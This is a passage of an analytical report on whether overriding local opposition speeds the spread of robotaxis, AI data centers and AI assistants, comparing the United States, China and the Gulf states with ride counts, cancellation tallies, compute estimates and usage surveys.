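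Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in every city it serves (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The order will remain in effect until the company shows that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles.

China's 2026 halt also followed a technical failure, but it stopped new permits for the whole industry. California restricted one company on one type of road and published its reasons. Waymo still gave fewer rides under this milder response. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) estimates from the commission's data that Waymo's California rides averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, 9 percent below June, while freeway service was mostly suspended. Hubbard notes that the drop matches the freeway pause.

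### New York

New York's traffic law is written for cars with a person holding the wheel, so companies can't run cars with nobody in the driver's seat unless the law changes. In August 2025 New York City let Waymo test up to eight cars in Manhattan and downtown Brooklyn with a trained employee at the wheel.

In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed a robotaxi pilot that towns and cities outside New York City could choose to join. The state would set the conditions, and each company would pay $1 million to take part. This was nearly the opposite of the Texas law, since no place would get robotaxis unless its own government asked for them.

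Hochul withdrew the plan on February 19. Labor unions, street safety groups and the Independent Drivers Guild, which represents ride-hailing drivers and receives support from Uber, had opposed or doubted it. Streetsblog Empire State's *Gov. Hochul Just Says ‘Way-No’ to Driverless Cabs* (2026) reports that neither house of the legislature had yet published its response to the budget. The political strategist Jack O'Donnell called it "almost unprecedented" for a governor to drop her own initiative at that stage. A spokesman for Hochul said conversations with legislators and others had shown too little support.

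Hochul expected to lose and gave up the pilot early, though no court or legislature had blocked it. Chinese officials often give way in a similar manner, before a protest grows. She was also due to face voters that November, whereas officials in Wuhan had to worry about their superiors.

Waymo's New York City permit lapsed on March 31. No company may now run a driverless service in New York State, and two Bronx legislators have introduced a bill to ban robotaxis. Jefferson (2026) reports in *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* that Waymo spent about $1.1 million on lobbying in the first half of the year. In September the company began funding a group of former officials and community leaders to argue for driverless cars.

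Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, attributes the defeat to the mayor, the taxi lobby and the unions. The taxi trade had a particular reason to fight, because Uber's arrival had already destroyed most of the value of the city's taxi licenses, called medallions, which once sold for more than $1 million each. Uber's interests are mixed. Passengers in Austin and Atlanta book Waymo's cars through Uber's app, while the drivers' group that Uber supports in New York wants the state to ban them.

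The withdrawal probably delayed robotaxis in New York City less than the headlines suggest. Hochul's pilot excluded the city, and eight test cars with drivers are far from a public service. Buffalo, Albany and other places that might have joined the pilot lost more time.

### Boston, Washington and Chicago

Waymo's cars have also driven in Boston, Washington and Chicago without being able to open to the public.

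In Boston, city councilors proposed in 2025 to require a human safety operator in every automated car and a study of the effect on jobs. The Teamsters union, which represents many drivers, supported them. The larger obstacle is state law. Massachusetts has no law that clearly allows driverless cars, and Waymo has said it needs one before it can carry passengers. In Washington, D.C., companies may test with a person at the wheel, but driverless service needs new rules from the city. Waymo announced in March 2025 that it would open there in 2026 and later urged residents to lobby the council. Waymo was not carrying passengers in either city in the fall of 2026.

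Washington, D.C. is unusual because Congress can overturn its laws. If Congress wanted robotaxis in the capital, it could override the city council, as the Texas legislature overrode Austin's.

Shepherd (2026) reports in *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls* that an Illinois bill for an autonomous vehicle pilot has stalled while ride-hailing drivers warn about lost jobs. Waymo meanwhile has people driving its cars around Chicago to map the streets.

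These four cities matter because demand for robotaxis should be high there. They are large and dense, and many residents don't have a car. Waymo has raised $16 billion from investors this year and borrowed another $5 billion, and its cars already operate in San Francisco, which is also dense. Snow remains a difficulty in all four cities, but a lack of permission is probably keeping Waymo out now.

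### Where Waymo grew

Waymo's weekly paid rides grew tenfold in 22 months, from about 50,000 in May 2024 to 250,000 in April 2025, more than 400,000 in February 2026 and 500,000 in late March. Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than triple the 2024 total, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026).

The company's official count has hardly changed since then, and in November 2026 it was still more than half a million rides a week. According to the state's more exact figures for California, Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week, a record and 50 percent more than in September 2025. The weekly rate was only 8 percent higher than in April, so growth in California has slowed.

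In February 2026 Waymo served six metropolitan areas in five states, according to Fortune's *Google raises another 16 billion for self driving taxi unit Waymo* (2026). It served 14 by September, when Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026) reported the opening of Denver, San Diego and Tampa.

| State | Open in February 2026 | Added by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
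| Texas | Austin | Dallas, Houston, San Antonio |
| Florida | Miami | Orlando, Tampa |
| California | San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles | San Diego |
| Arizona | Phoenix | |
| Georgia | Atlanta | |
| Tennessee | | Nashville |
| Colorado | | Denver |

Five of the eight new areas are in Texas and Florida. Both states, along with Tennessee and Colorado, have laws that stop cities from banning driverless cars or setting their own standards for them. In California, state agencies decide whether driverless cars can operate. None of the cities on the list had the power to keep Waymo out.

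This supports the claim that overriding local objections speeds a technology up, but the states that bar local rules also differ in other ways. Most are warm and have wide, modern roads, and several have weak unions. A company choosing its next city would favor those conditions even if every council had a veto. Denver, where it snows, is the main exception. It is also unclear how many of the councils would have refused.

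Waymo also has few cars in the new areas. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces a count, credited to Bloomberg, of at least 3,800 Waymo cars in September. More than 1,200 were in the San Francisco area and more than 900 in Los Angeles. Texas had roughly 500, most of them in Austin, and the eight new areas together had perhaps an eighth of the fleet. Preemption laws helped Waymo expand to more cities, but more than half of its rides still came from California, which has the most demanding permit requirements in the country.

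### How large the services are

Waymo gives half a million rides a week across all its cities, fewer than taxis and ride-hailing cars give in New York City in a single day. Its cars drove nearly 48 percent of their California miles without a passenger between July and September, up from 41 percent in the previous quarter. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that cars were getting ready to serve new areas.

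Waymo and several smaller businesses that Alphabet groups with it lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. Few investors would fund losses on that scale, and permission to operate does not reduce them.

Waymo wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later, according to a Semafor report relayed by Stumpf (2026) in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. The first target looks out of reach because FutureSearch, a company that produces forecasts with AI, counted 4,488 vehicles in Waymo's recall notices from November.

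Even at the present size, some drivers appear to be losing income. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports that the data firm Gridwise found ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked less and earned less since Waymo arrived. This before-and-after comparison can't separate Waymo's effect from the effects of other changes in the city. But if the loss is real, drivers in Los Angeles had the same grievance as drivers in New York and much less chance of stopping the cars, because a commission that does not depend on their votes made the decision.

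### Dubai and Abu Dhabi

Dubai and Abu Dhabi are the two largest of the seven monarchies that make up the United Arab Emirates. If the power to override public resistance were enough, robotaxis should have spread there first.

Opponents of robotaxis in Dubai would have few ways to resist them. Most taxi drivers there are migrants, largely from South Asia, and their right to live in the country usually depends on having a job there. The country has no independent trade unions, and strikes are illegal. Workers still sometimes win concessions. In May 2022, Deliveroo dropped a planned pay cut after its Dubai riders stopped work. But drivers have no council or elected legislature that could refuse a permit on their behalf. Dubai's transport authority licenses both taxis and robotaxis, and the government, which wants robotaxis, owns most of the city's largest taxi company, the most powerful incumbent.

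Dubai's ruler announced in 2016 that a quarter of all journeys in the city would be driverless by 2030. The target covers all transport, including the Dubai Metro, which has been driverless since 2009, so the city could come much closer to meeting it than its number of robotaxis suggests.

In 2021 Dubai's transport authority chose Cruise as its only robotaxi operator until 2029. Cruise was to start carrying passengers in 2023 and have as many as 4,000 cars by 2030. Cruise's collapse in San Francisco ended that plan. The authority turned to other companies, and in March 2025 it agreed with Baidu on 100 Apollo Go cars by the end of that year and at least 1,000 by 2028. Apollo Go did not receive a permit to test without anyone in the car until January 2026.

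Dubai waited about three years longer than planned for robotaxis, even though it had money, a willing government and hardly any organized opposition. The supplier's technology was the constraint. Dubai also imports its robotaxis, so it depended on decisions by California regulators, whom it could not overrule.

Abu Dhabi moved faster. The Chinese company WeRide has run trials there since 2021. In November 2025 it began carrying paying passengers without a safety employee, through Uber's app, in a limited part of the city. It had about 100 cars in Abu Dhabi at the time. In early 2026, WeRide and Uber announced a plan for at least 1,200 cars across the Middle East by 2027. Abu Dhabi aims for a quarter of trips to be driverless by 2040.

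The services are tiny compared with these targets. Dubai has about 13,000 taxis, so even the 100 Apollo Go cars that Baidu promised for 2025 would equal less than 1 percent of that number. By September 2026, Waymo had more than 300 cars in Austin, a metropolitan area with fewer people than Dubai.

Low wages may also slow robotaxis in the Gulf, as they may slow automation in Chinese factories, because a company saves less by replacing a driver in Dubai than in Los Angeles.

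### Waymo and Apollo Go

Waymo reports paid rides a week at irregular intervals. Dividing Baidu's quarterly totals for Apollo Go by 13 weeks makes the two roughly comparable.

| Date | Waymo, paid rides a week | Apollo Go, average rides a week that quarter |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 | 69,000 |
| August 2024 | 100,000 | 76,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | 169,000 |
| February 2026 | More than 400,000 | 246,000 |
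| Late March 2026 | 500,000 | 246,000 (best week above 350,000) |

Apollo Go was ahead in the spring of 2024, but Waymo passed it that summer, before the reported freeze on Chinese permits late that year. The freeze therefore cannot explain why Apollo Go lost the lead, though it may have widened the gap. In 2025, Waymo gave 15 million rides and Apollo Go about 10 million. Waymo's lead looks larger by distance. In the third quarter of 2026, its cars drove 33.3 million miles (about 54 million kilometers) in California alone, while Apollo Go's cars drove about 34 million kilometers in all its cities.

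The number of cities is a less useful measure. Baidu reported early in 2026 that Apollo Go had reached 26 cities worldwide, almost twice as many as Waymo, but that total includes cities where the company is only testing.

Waymo gives more rides than Apollo Go mostly because it has more cars. In California, Waymo gave 357,000 rides a week with about 2,100 cars, or roughly 24 a day per car. In the spring of 2025, Apollo Go gave about 169,000 rides a week with just over 1,000 driverless cars, also about 24 a day per car. Both results are probably too high, since the fleet counts are minimums and some of Apollo Go's rides at the time still had a safety driver in the car. But nothing suggests that a Chinese robotaxi is less busy than an American one.

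One reason is that each car brings in far more revenue in America. At Wuhan's mid-2024 fares, an Apollo Go car that gave 20 rides of 10 kilometers a day brought in at most 320 yuan, or about $45. Obi, an app that compares ride prices, found in 2025 that an average Waymo ride in San Francisco cost about $20, several dollars more than Uber or Lyft. At that price, 20 rides a day would bring in about $400. Fares are higher in San Francisco largely because human drivers there cost more. Waymo's cars are much more expensive than Apollo Go's, but the higher revenue still gives an American company a stronger reason to build a large fleet.

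Investors' money matters too. Waymo's parent company has been willing to lose billions of dollars on it, which would be an advantage under any political system.

Apollo Go is also just one of several Chinese operators. Together, its cars, Pony.ai's 1,700 and WeRide's 1,000 or more worldwide would make China's fleet about as large as Waymo's, but China has four times as many people as the United States. Waymo's American competitors, such as Tesla and Amazon's Zoox, are much smaller.

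The largest robotaxi company has therefore come from a country with elections, independent courts and hundreds of city councils, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that requiring public consent slows the spread of this technology. But a comparison of two companies can't separate the effect of the political system from those of wages, capital and engineering. Much of Waymo's growth also happened where a state had already taken the decision away from its cities, so the American figures don't show how much requiring consent slows the spread.

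Comparing American states is more informative, because the company, the cars and the federal rules are the same. Waymo was testing in New York City and Nashville in the same months of 2025. A year later, it had more than 100 cars open to the public in Nashville, where the city could not refuse, but did not even have a permit to test in New York.

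## Data centers in the United States and China

Unlike a robotaxi company, which can leave a hostile city for another, a data center has to stay where it is for decades, and in most of the United States the city or county has to approve the site. Americans are increasingly using that power to block data centers. In China, data centers have met almost no open opposition, yet China is far behind the United States, at least in building the large sites that AI needs. This suggests that the power to override resistance is not the most important factor.

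### What the buildings do and why neighbors object

AI companies use thousands of chips for weeks to train a model, and then need more chips to answer users' questions. By 2025 the largest systems had more than 100,000 AI chips, cost billions of dollars and drew as much power as a medium-sized city, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). In its dataset of more than 500 systems, the United States had about 75 percent of the computing capacity and China 15 percent.

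People in a town that refuses a data center can still use a chatbot that runs in another state. Local refusals therefore slow the spread of AI only if they add up to a national shortage of computing capacity.

Residents complain most about electricity bills. A utility that builds lines and power plants for a new data center normally spreads the cost over all its customers. Lorraine McAvoy, a resident quoted by Fortune (2026), said the cost "goes to the people, the consumers of the utility." Customers of PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to Illinois, would pay $14.7 billion to reserve power plants in 2025–26. PJM's independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of that to data centers.

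Many sites also evaporate large amounts of water to cool the chips, and their fans and backup generators are loud. In Springdale, Pennsylvania, a developer wants to put a 47-acre facility about 100 feet from a row of houses, according to News From The States' *‘We don’t want it’* (2026). Tax breaks add to the anger, because a finished data center employs few people. Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026) reports that Texas exempts data centers from sales tax, at a projected cost approaching $3.3 billion.

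Polls show broad opposition to having a data center nearby. A late-2025 Ipsos survey cited in Tom's Hardware's *More than 75 data center build-outs worth $130 billion* found that nearly half of Americans did not want a new one, and a later poll in TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* found 59 percent against. The polls used different wording, so the higher figure does not prove that opposition grew.

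### How much opponents have blocked

Three organizations count the affected projects differently. Data Center Watch, run by an AI security company, counts projects that opponents delayed or blocked. Relae counts only projects that stopped because of community opposition. The energy news site Heatmap counts cancellations using public records and financial information.

*Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan*, from the market research company Industrial Info Resources, gives the best available measure of planned building. The company tracks about $3 trillion of investment in 3,146 American projects due to start construction between 2026 and 2030.

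| Count | Period in 2026 | What it includes | Projects | Value | Share of the $3 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January–March | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | $130 billion | 4.3% |
| Data Center Watch | April–June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion | 2.3% |
| Relae | July–September | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion | 2.1% |
| Heatmap | January–early October | Canceled | Not stated | More than $260 billion | 8.7% |

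The first row comes from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) and the second from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The other two come from McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) and Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026).

The counts clearly disagree. Heatmap finds more money lost to cancellations alone in nine months than Data Center Watch finds in blocked and delayed projects together in six. Relae's total since 2024 is about the same as Heatmap's for 2026. (Johnson (2026), in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, gives Relae's total as $271 million, evidently a slip for billion, since one quarter came to $64 billion.)

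Data Center Watch also counts delays that residents did not cause, using language models and human analysts to collect cases. Exponent (2025), an engineering consultancy, reviewed an earlier Data Center Watch report and found that ordinary permitting had held up many of the projects. Several large projects had met no local opposition; the developer had withdrawn one proposal and filed a similar one nearby.

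Relae's count is the most informative about vetoes. Local governments formally denied seven of the 16 projects and blocked four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. Opponents had stopped seven projects in the same quarter a year earlier. The 16 projects equal only 0.5 percent of the number on Industrial Info's list, but they averaged $4 billion each, against less than $1 billion for a typical project on the list. Opponents are therefore stopping large projects, which matter most for AI.

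If developers kept losing projects at the rate Heatmap found, they would lose more than half of the $3 trillion by the end of 2030. That figure probably overstates the effect on computing capacity. Developers often propose more sites than they intend to use because they don't know which will get power, and a company refused in one county can apply in another. None of the three counts measures lost chips or megawatts.

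Local opposition is also only one cause of delay. The research company Sightline Climate estimated in February that 30 to 50 percent of the data center capacity due in 2026 might be late. Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion* lists power supply and permitting as causes alongside local opposition, and the estimate does not break down the delays by cause.

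So far the largest data centers have kept growing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, finds that the record for the most computing power in one data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and every record holder it names is American. But companies planned those sites before the opposition became strong. Most projects canceled in 2026 would have opened in 2027 or later, so the effect of this year's refusals hasn't appeared yet.

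### Moratoria and the midterm elections

Opponents have moved from fighting single projects to asking for moratoria, which temporarily stop a government from accepting any applications. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later. Lawmakers filed more than 300 state bills on data centers in the first six weeks of 2026 and proposed statewide moratoria in 14 states. Maine came within one House vote of adopting the first statewide moratorium.

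New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, dropped her robotaxi plan in February and then started the first statewide data center moratorium, which applied to new "hyperscale" centers, the largest kind. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported in August that other governors and legislators were wary of following her, but by then most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. In September, Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) described governments from Alaska to Florida acting before any developer had made a proposal.

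In the 2026 elections, voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centers by November 4, most of them on November 3. They chose tighter controls in 46, according to a Ballotpedia count reported in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026). These places were not typical, since measures usually reach the ballot where opponents are already organized. Even so, the results will worry council members thinking of approving a project. Six days later, the council of Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 to extend its moratorium to June 30, 2027.

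The effect on who won office is less clear. Texas elected a Democratic governor, Gina Hinojosa, who during the campaign had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. James Talarico, who won the Senate race there, wants to end the sales tax exemption. But the presence of data centers had mixed effects on the vote in rural counties, and the candidates disagreed about much else. McLaren's outlet, Planetizen, also reports that some leading House Democrats now want a national moratorium.

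### Attempts to override local refusals

Cities and counties get their powers from their states, so a state can take them back. West Virginia did this for data centers in 2025 with House Bill 2014, which bars cities and counties from using zoning, noise or land-use rules to limit projects that the state has certified. Residents of Tucker County were fighting a project near two small tourist towns. If the state certifies it, the county can no longer use those rules to restrict it.

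Developers have also used the courts. In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, Michigan, refused to rezone farmland for a $7 billion data center meant for OpenAI and Oracle. The developer and the landowners sued. The township, which has a small budget for lawyers, settled within weeks and let the project go ahead, so its refusal caused very little delay.

A company can sometimes proceed with a project after a city rejects it. Tucson's council voted unanimously in August 2025 not to annex the land for a data center called Project Blue. Annexation would have given the data center city water. The developer changed the design to use less water and kept the project outside the city limits, and state regulators approved its power contract that December.

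The federal government has done less to override local opposition to data centers than its statements suggest. *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026) reports that President Trump said communities opposing data centers "want to end up being backwards and poor." In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up federal permits and open federal land, and the Department of Energy chose four of its own sites, where county zoning boards have no authority. But an ordinary site on private land depends mostly on local zoning, which the order did not change. That December, Trump issued an order asking for a law to preempt state AI rules, but it largely exempted state rules on data center infrastructure.

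State power can also block data centers. New York's moratorium applies even to towns that would have welcomed one, and a governor who can overrule counties can use that power as easily to stop a project as to approve it.

### China's computing hubs

China's central government plans where data centers go. In 2021, under its "Eastern Data Western Computing" program, it set up eight national computing hubs and steered new building away from the crowded eastern cities toward western provinces with cheap land, a cool climate, and wind and solar power. Training and other work that can wait goes west, while services that need an instant reply can stay near their users. *China's AI ambitions hum in Guizhou's hills* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, reports that data centers must get 80 percent of their power from renewable sources by the end of the decade, which also pushes operators west.

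The results are visible in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia once known for potatoes. By the end of 2025 it had attracted 84 data center projects worth more than 500 billion yuan ($74 billion), and data services there used 85 percent more electricity in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier (Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026)). In August Inner Mongolia signed another 12 projects worth 186 billion yuan, according to The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*. Ulanqab attracts data centers because its electricity is cheaper than coastal cities can offer, Chen explains in *Ulanqab Turns Into China's Top AI Data Center Hub* for the business news site Yicai. High electricity costs and energy quotas are likely to limit capacity in some other regions (The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities*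 (2026)).

Developers in China face few of the hurdles that slow American projects. The state controls the land, state-owned companies build the power lines, and local officials want the investment. AFP's reporters found residents of Guian, in Guizhou province, pleased with the new road and jobs closer to home, though they also noted that China tightly controls dissent, especially over central policy.

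Residents may also have less to complain about. The Chinese government keeps household electricity prices low, largely at the expense of industrial customers, so a new data center doesn't raise the neighbors' bills. Data centers also frighten people less than the chemical plants that protesters stopped in Xiamen and elsewhere. Water could become a grievance in Ulanqab, which is prone to drought (CNA, *China's 'potato capital' cultivates new crop of data centres*, 2026). Money could become one too. Guizhou's economy grew by an average of 7.4 percent a year over the past decade, but its wage growth was the second lowest in the country and its government is among the most indebted.

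Easy approval also led to waste, some of which council hearings might have prevented. In March 2025, MIT Technology Review cited Chinese media reports that up to 80 percent of China's new computing capacity was unused. Local governments and inexperienced investors had built data centers quickly after ChatGPT appeared, and many of the centers had the wrong chips or were too far from users for the available work.

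The surplus seems to have since become a shortage, at least of good chips. Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that in September 2026 Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, shelved plans to sell them abroad because it could not meet demand at home.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei's data center in Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centers. In November 2026, Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated for Epoch AI that it had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

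Huawei doesn't publish the number of chips at the site, so Epoch estimated it. Analysts counted the cooling units visible in satellite images and estimated how much heat these could remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside could use. They then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips the company would have had available as each building opened. They arrived at about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model.

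A 910C has about 76% of the computing power of Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick, so the Horinger site has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s. The true number could plausibly be between 36,000 and 141,000. Colossus 2 has the equivalent of about 1.1 million, or 14 times the central estimate for Horinger. Even at the top of the range, Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

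Permission did not delay construction at Huawei's Horinger campus. Crews began clearing land in all three of its zones at once after an official ceremony in October 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, and satellite images show that villages were demolished to make way for it. The first AI building was running by June 2025. Elon Musk's xAI bought the warehouse for Colossus 2 only in March 2025, and people in Memphis and across the state line in Mississippi objected to the noise and exhaust of its gas turbines. Within 20 months, Colossus 2 was still far larger than Horinger.

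This comparison covers only one pair of sites, and xAI had support from local business leaders and officials that developers elsewhere have lost. But the national figures also point to chip supply as the cause. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips to all its customers, which together have about 60 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2. Huawei could not have filled one site of that size, however many villages in Inner Mongolia were cleared, and each chip it installs in Horinger is one fewer for other Chinese data centers.

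Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. American export controls keep China from importing the best chipmaking machines and the fast memory that AI chips need. In the terms of the first section, equipment was the binding constraint, and the power to override public resistance at home gives a government no control over factories in Taiwan or South Korea.

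### What would reverse the balance

China's ease of building data centers would start to matter if it had more chips than places to put them. The quickest way to reach that point is to import chips. In December 2025 the Trump administration said it would let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, which does about as much arithmetic per second as an H100 and has more memory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself before 2028 or 2029. That would be enough for two to three sites the size of Colossus 2.

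Those chips would need roughly 4 gigawatts of power, and China could probably find the land and electricity for them sooner than the United States. One campus in Ulanqab, the largest Chinese site in Epoch's estimates above, already has 221 megawatts of computers and should reach 700 by the third quarter of 2027 (Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*). If China had enough chips, its fast approval of such sites would give it more computing power within a year or two.

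China is unlikely to make that many chips itself by then. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable memory to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, as Chinese memory makers expand. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly 3 times to 9. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, it would have as much memory as Nvidia but a ninth of the computing per gigabyte, so its total computing output would still be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

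American opposition would also have to grow a great deal. Even if it halved planned construction in the United States, American companies would still have several times China's capacity, and developers would move some of the blocked projects abroad, as OpenAI's partners are already doing in Abu Dhabi. Local refusals would have to last and extend to Texas and the other states where developers now go when a county turns them away.

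In *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a LessWrong discussion of a Huawei paper, one commenter expects the two trends to meet after 2030. By then China may have mastered the machines that print the most advanced chips, while the United States may be short of power. The commenter gives no probability for either, and slow utilities could cause an American power shortage as easily as angry residents could. But residents can block power lines and gas plants as well as data centers, so their opposition would make a shortage worse. For now, many of the American bans are temporary. Edmond's ends in June 2027, well before China is likely to have the chips to take advantage of it.

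## AI assistants at home and at work

Anyone with a phone can start using an AI assistant such as ChatGPT without a city council's approval, and doing so doesn't take away anyone else's land or taxi license. A government's power to override resistance should matter less here than for railways, robotaxis or data centers, because there is little resistance to override. Yet use differs enormously between countries, which suggests that causes other than politics can produce very large gaps.

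### Who uses AI

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who have used generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images or code on request.

| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 64.0% | 70.1% |
| Singapore | 58.6% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
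| Norway | 45.3% | 46.4% | 48.6% |
| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% |
| China | 15.4% | 16.3% | 16.4% |
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% |

In the second quarter of 2026, generative AI use reached 73.3 percent in the UAE, 64.3 percent in Singapore, 49.4 percent in Norway and 33 percent in the United States, according to the Emirati newspaper البيان (*الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %*, 2026).

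Microsoft estimates AI use from telemetry, the usage data that devices running its software send back to the company. It counts the users of common AI products in each country, then adjusts for other devices, phones and how many people are online, as its chief data scientist, Juan Lavista Ferres, explained on the company's podcast, Tools and Weapons with Brad Smith. For example, if 40 percent of the internet users Microsoft can observe in a country use AI, and 70 percent of working-age people are online, the estimate is 28 percent (0.4 × 0.7) before any correction for phones.

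The phone correction is probably the weakest step, because Microsoft sees much more of what people do on computers than on phones. In the UAE, nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, and many of them do manual work. If office workers with computers use AI more than builders with phones do, the UAE's figure is too high. Microsoft also gives twelve West African countries the same share, 10.1 percent, so it evidently estimated them as a group. These include Ghana, a democracy, and Mali, a military dictatorship, so the data cannot show any difference between the two.

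Surveys give different figures from Microsoft's. In 2025 Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, found that about 48 percent of Danes and 56 percent of Norwegians aged 16 to 74 had used generative AI in the previous three months. Microsoft's figure for Denmark in the second half of that year was 28.7 percent. In the United States, a survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found in August 2025 that about 55 percent of people aged 18 to 64 used generative AI. Norway is 18 points ahead of the United States in Microsoft's figures for late 2025, but almost level with it in the surveys. The surveys cover different age groups and ask different questions, so this doesn't prove that the two countries are equal, but a lead of ten or even twenty points on Microsoft's list may not be real.

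Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, publishes another measure, the AI Usage Index. Anthropic's *Economic Research* explains that the index divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. A country with 1 percent of the working-age people and 3 percent of the use scores 3. In September 2025 Anthropic put Singapore at 4.6, Canada at 2.9, India at 0.27 and Nigeria at 0.2. *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Australia had taken first place by July 2026, with a score above 6. Claude is only one product, and it is especially popular with programmers. The index also leaves out China, the country that matters most to the claim, because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude there.

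### Why China's figure is probably too low

Microsoft estimates China's share at 16.4 percent, behind India, Romania and Vietnam. It also estimates that China gained only 0.1 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026, while the world gained 1.5. That quarter, Alibaba and Tencent gave away billions of yuan in Lunar New Year promotions to attract chatbot users.

Microsoft's coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China, which makes its estimates for those countries less certain, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). Microsoft's breakdown by product also gives reason for doubt. Its *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) gives the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek 89 percent of the Chinese market, but QuestMobile, a Chinese firm that tracks phone apps, counted 172 million monthly users of ByteDance's chatbot Doubao in September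 2025 and 145 million of DeepSeek. Microsoft's data seem to miss many people who use Chinese assistants on their phones.

The China Internet Network Information Center reported 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5 percent of the population. China has about 965 million people aged 15 to 64. If every user were in that age group, they would make up 53 percent of it, close to the 55 percent in the American survey two months later. The true share must be lower, because some users are younger or older. The center also works for a government that wants high numbers, and may define a user broadly.

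China's share in mid-2025 was therefore between about 15 and 53 percent, and the American share was between about 26 and 55 percent. These ranges overlap too much to say with confidence which country's people use AI more.

### Income, internet access and political system

People in richer countries use AI more. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Microsoft's estimates, reports a strong correlation between AI use and GDP, and Anthropic (2026) considers GDP per person a good explanation of the differences in Claude use. Neither company tests whether a country's political system affects AI use after controlling for income and internet access.

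Microsoft estimates that 27.5 percent of working-age people in the Global North (broadly, the richer countries) use AI, and that 90.1 percent of the population is online. In the Global South the figures are 15.4 and 65.7 percent. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a rough estimate of AI use among people who are online, about 31 percent in the North and 23 percent in the South. If the South had the North's internet access and its internet users kept using AI at their present rate, its AI use would rise to about 21 percent, closing nearly half of the 12-point gap. But Microsoft's method multiplies by internet access, so part of this relationship is built into the numbers.

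Income explains much less of the variation in AI use among rich countries. By Microsoft's count, 44.2 percent of Spaniards used AI in early 2026, compared with 31.3 percent of Americans, who are much richer.

The Gulf states of the UAE, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Oman and Kuwait allow a better test of political systems because all are monarchies with oil or gas money, almost everyone online and little room for organized opposition. In the first quarter of 2026, their AI usage shares were 70.1, 41.8, 29.4, 26.5 and 21.1 percent, respectively. Without the UAE, that range is similar to the one among rich democracies, from 48.6 percent in Norway to 22.5 in Japan. AI use doesn't consistently follow regime type in poorer countries either. Vietnam, a one-party state, is at 26.5 percent, ahead of the Philippines and Indonesia, which hold competitive elections. Neighboring Laos, also a one-party state,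 is at 7.8.

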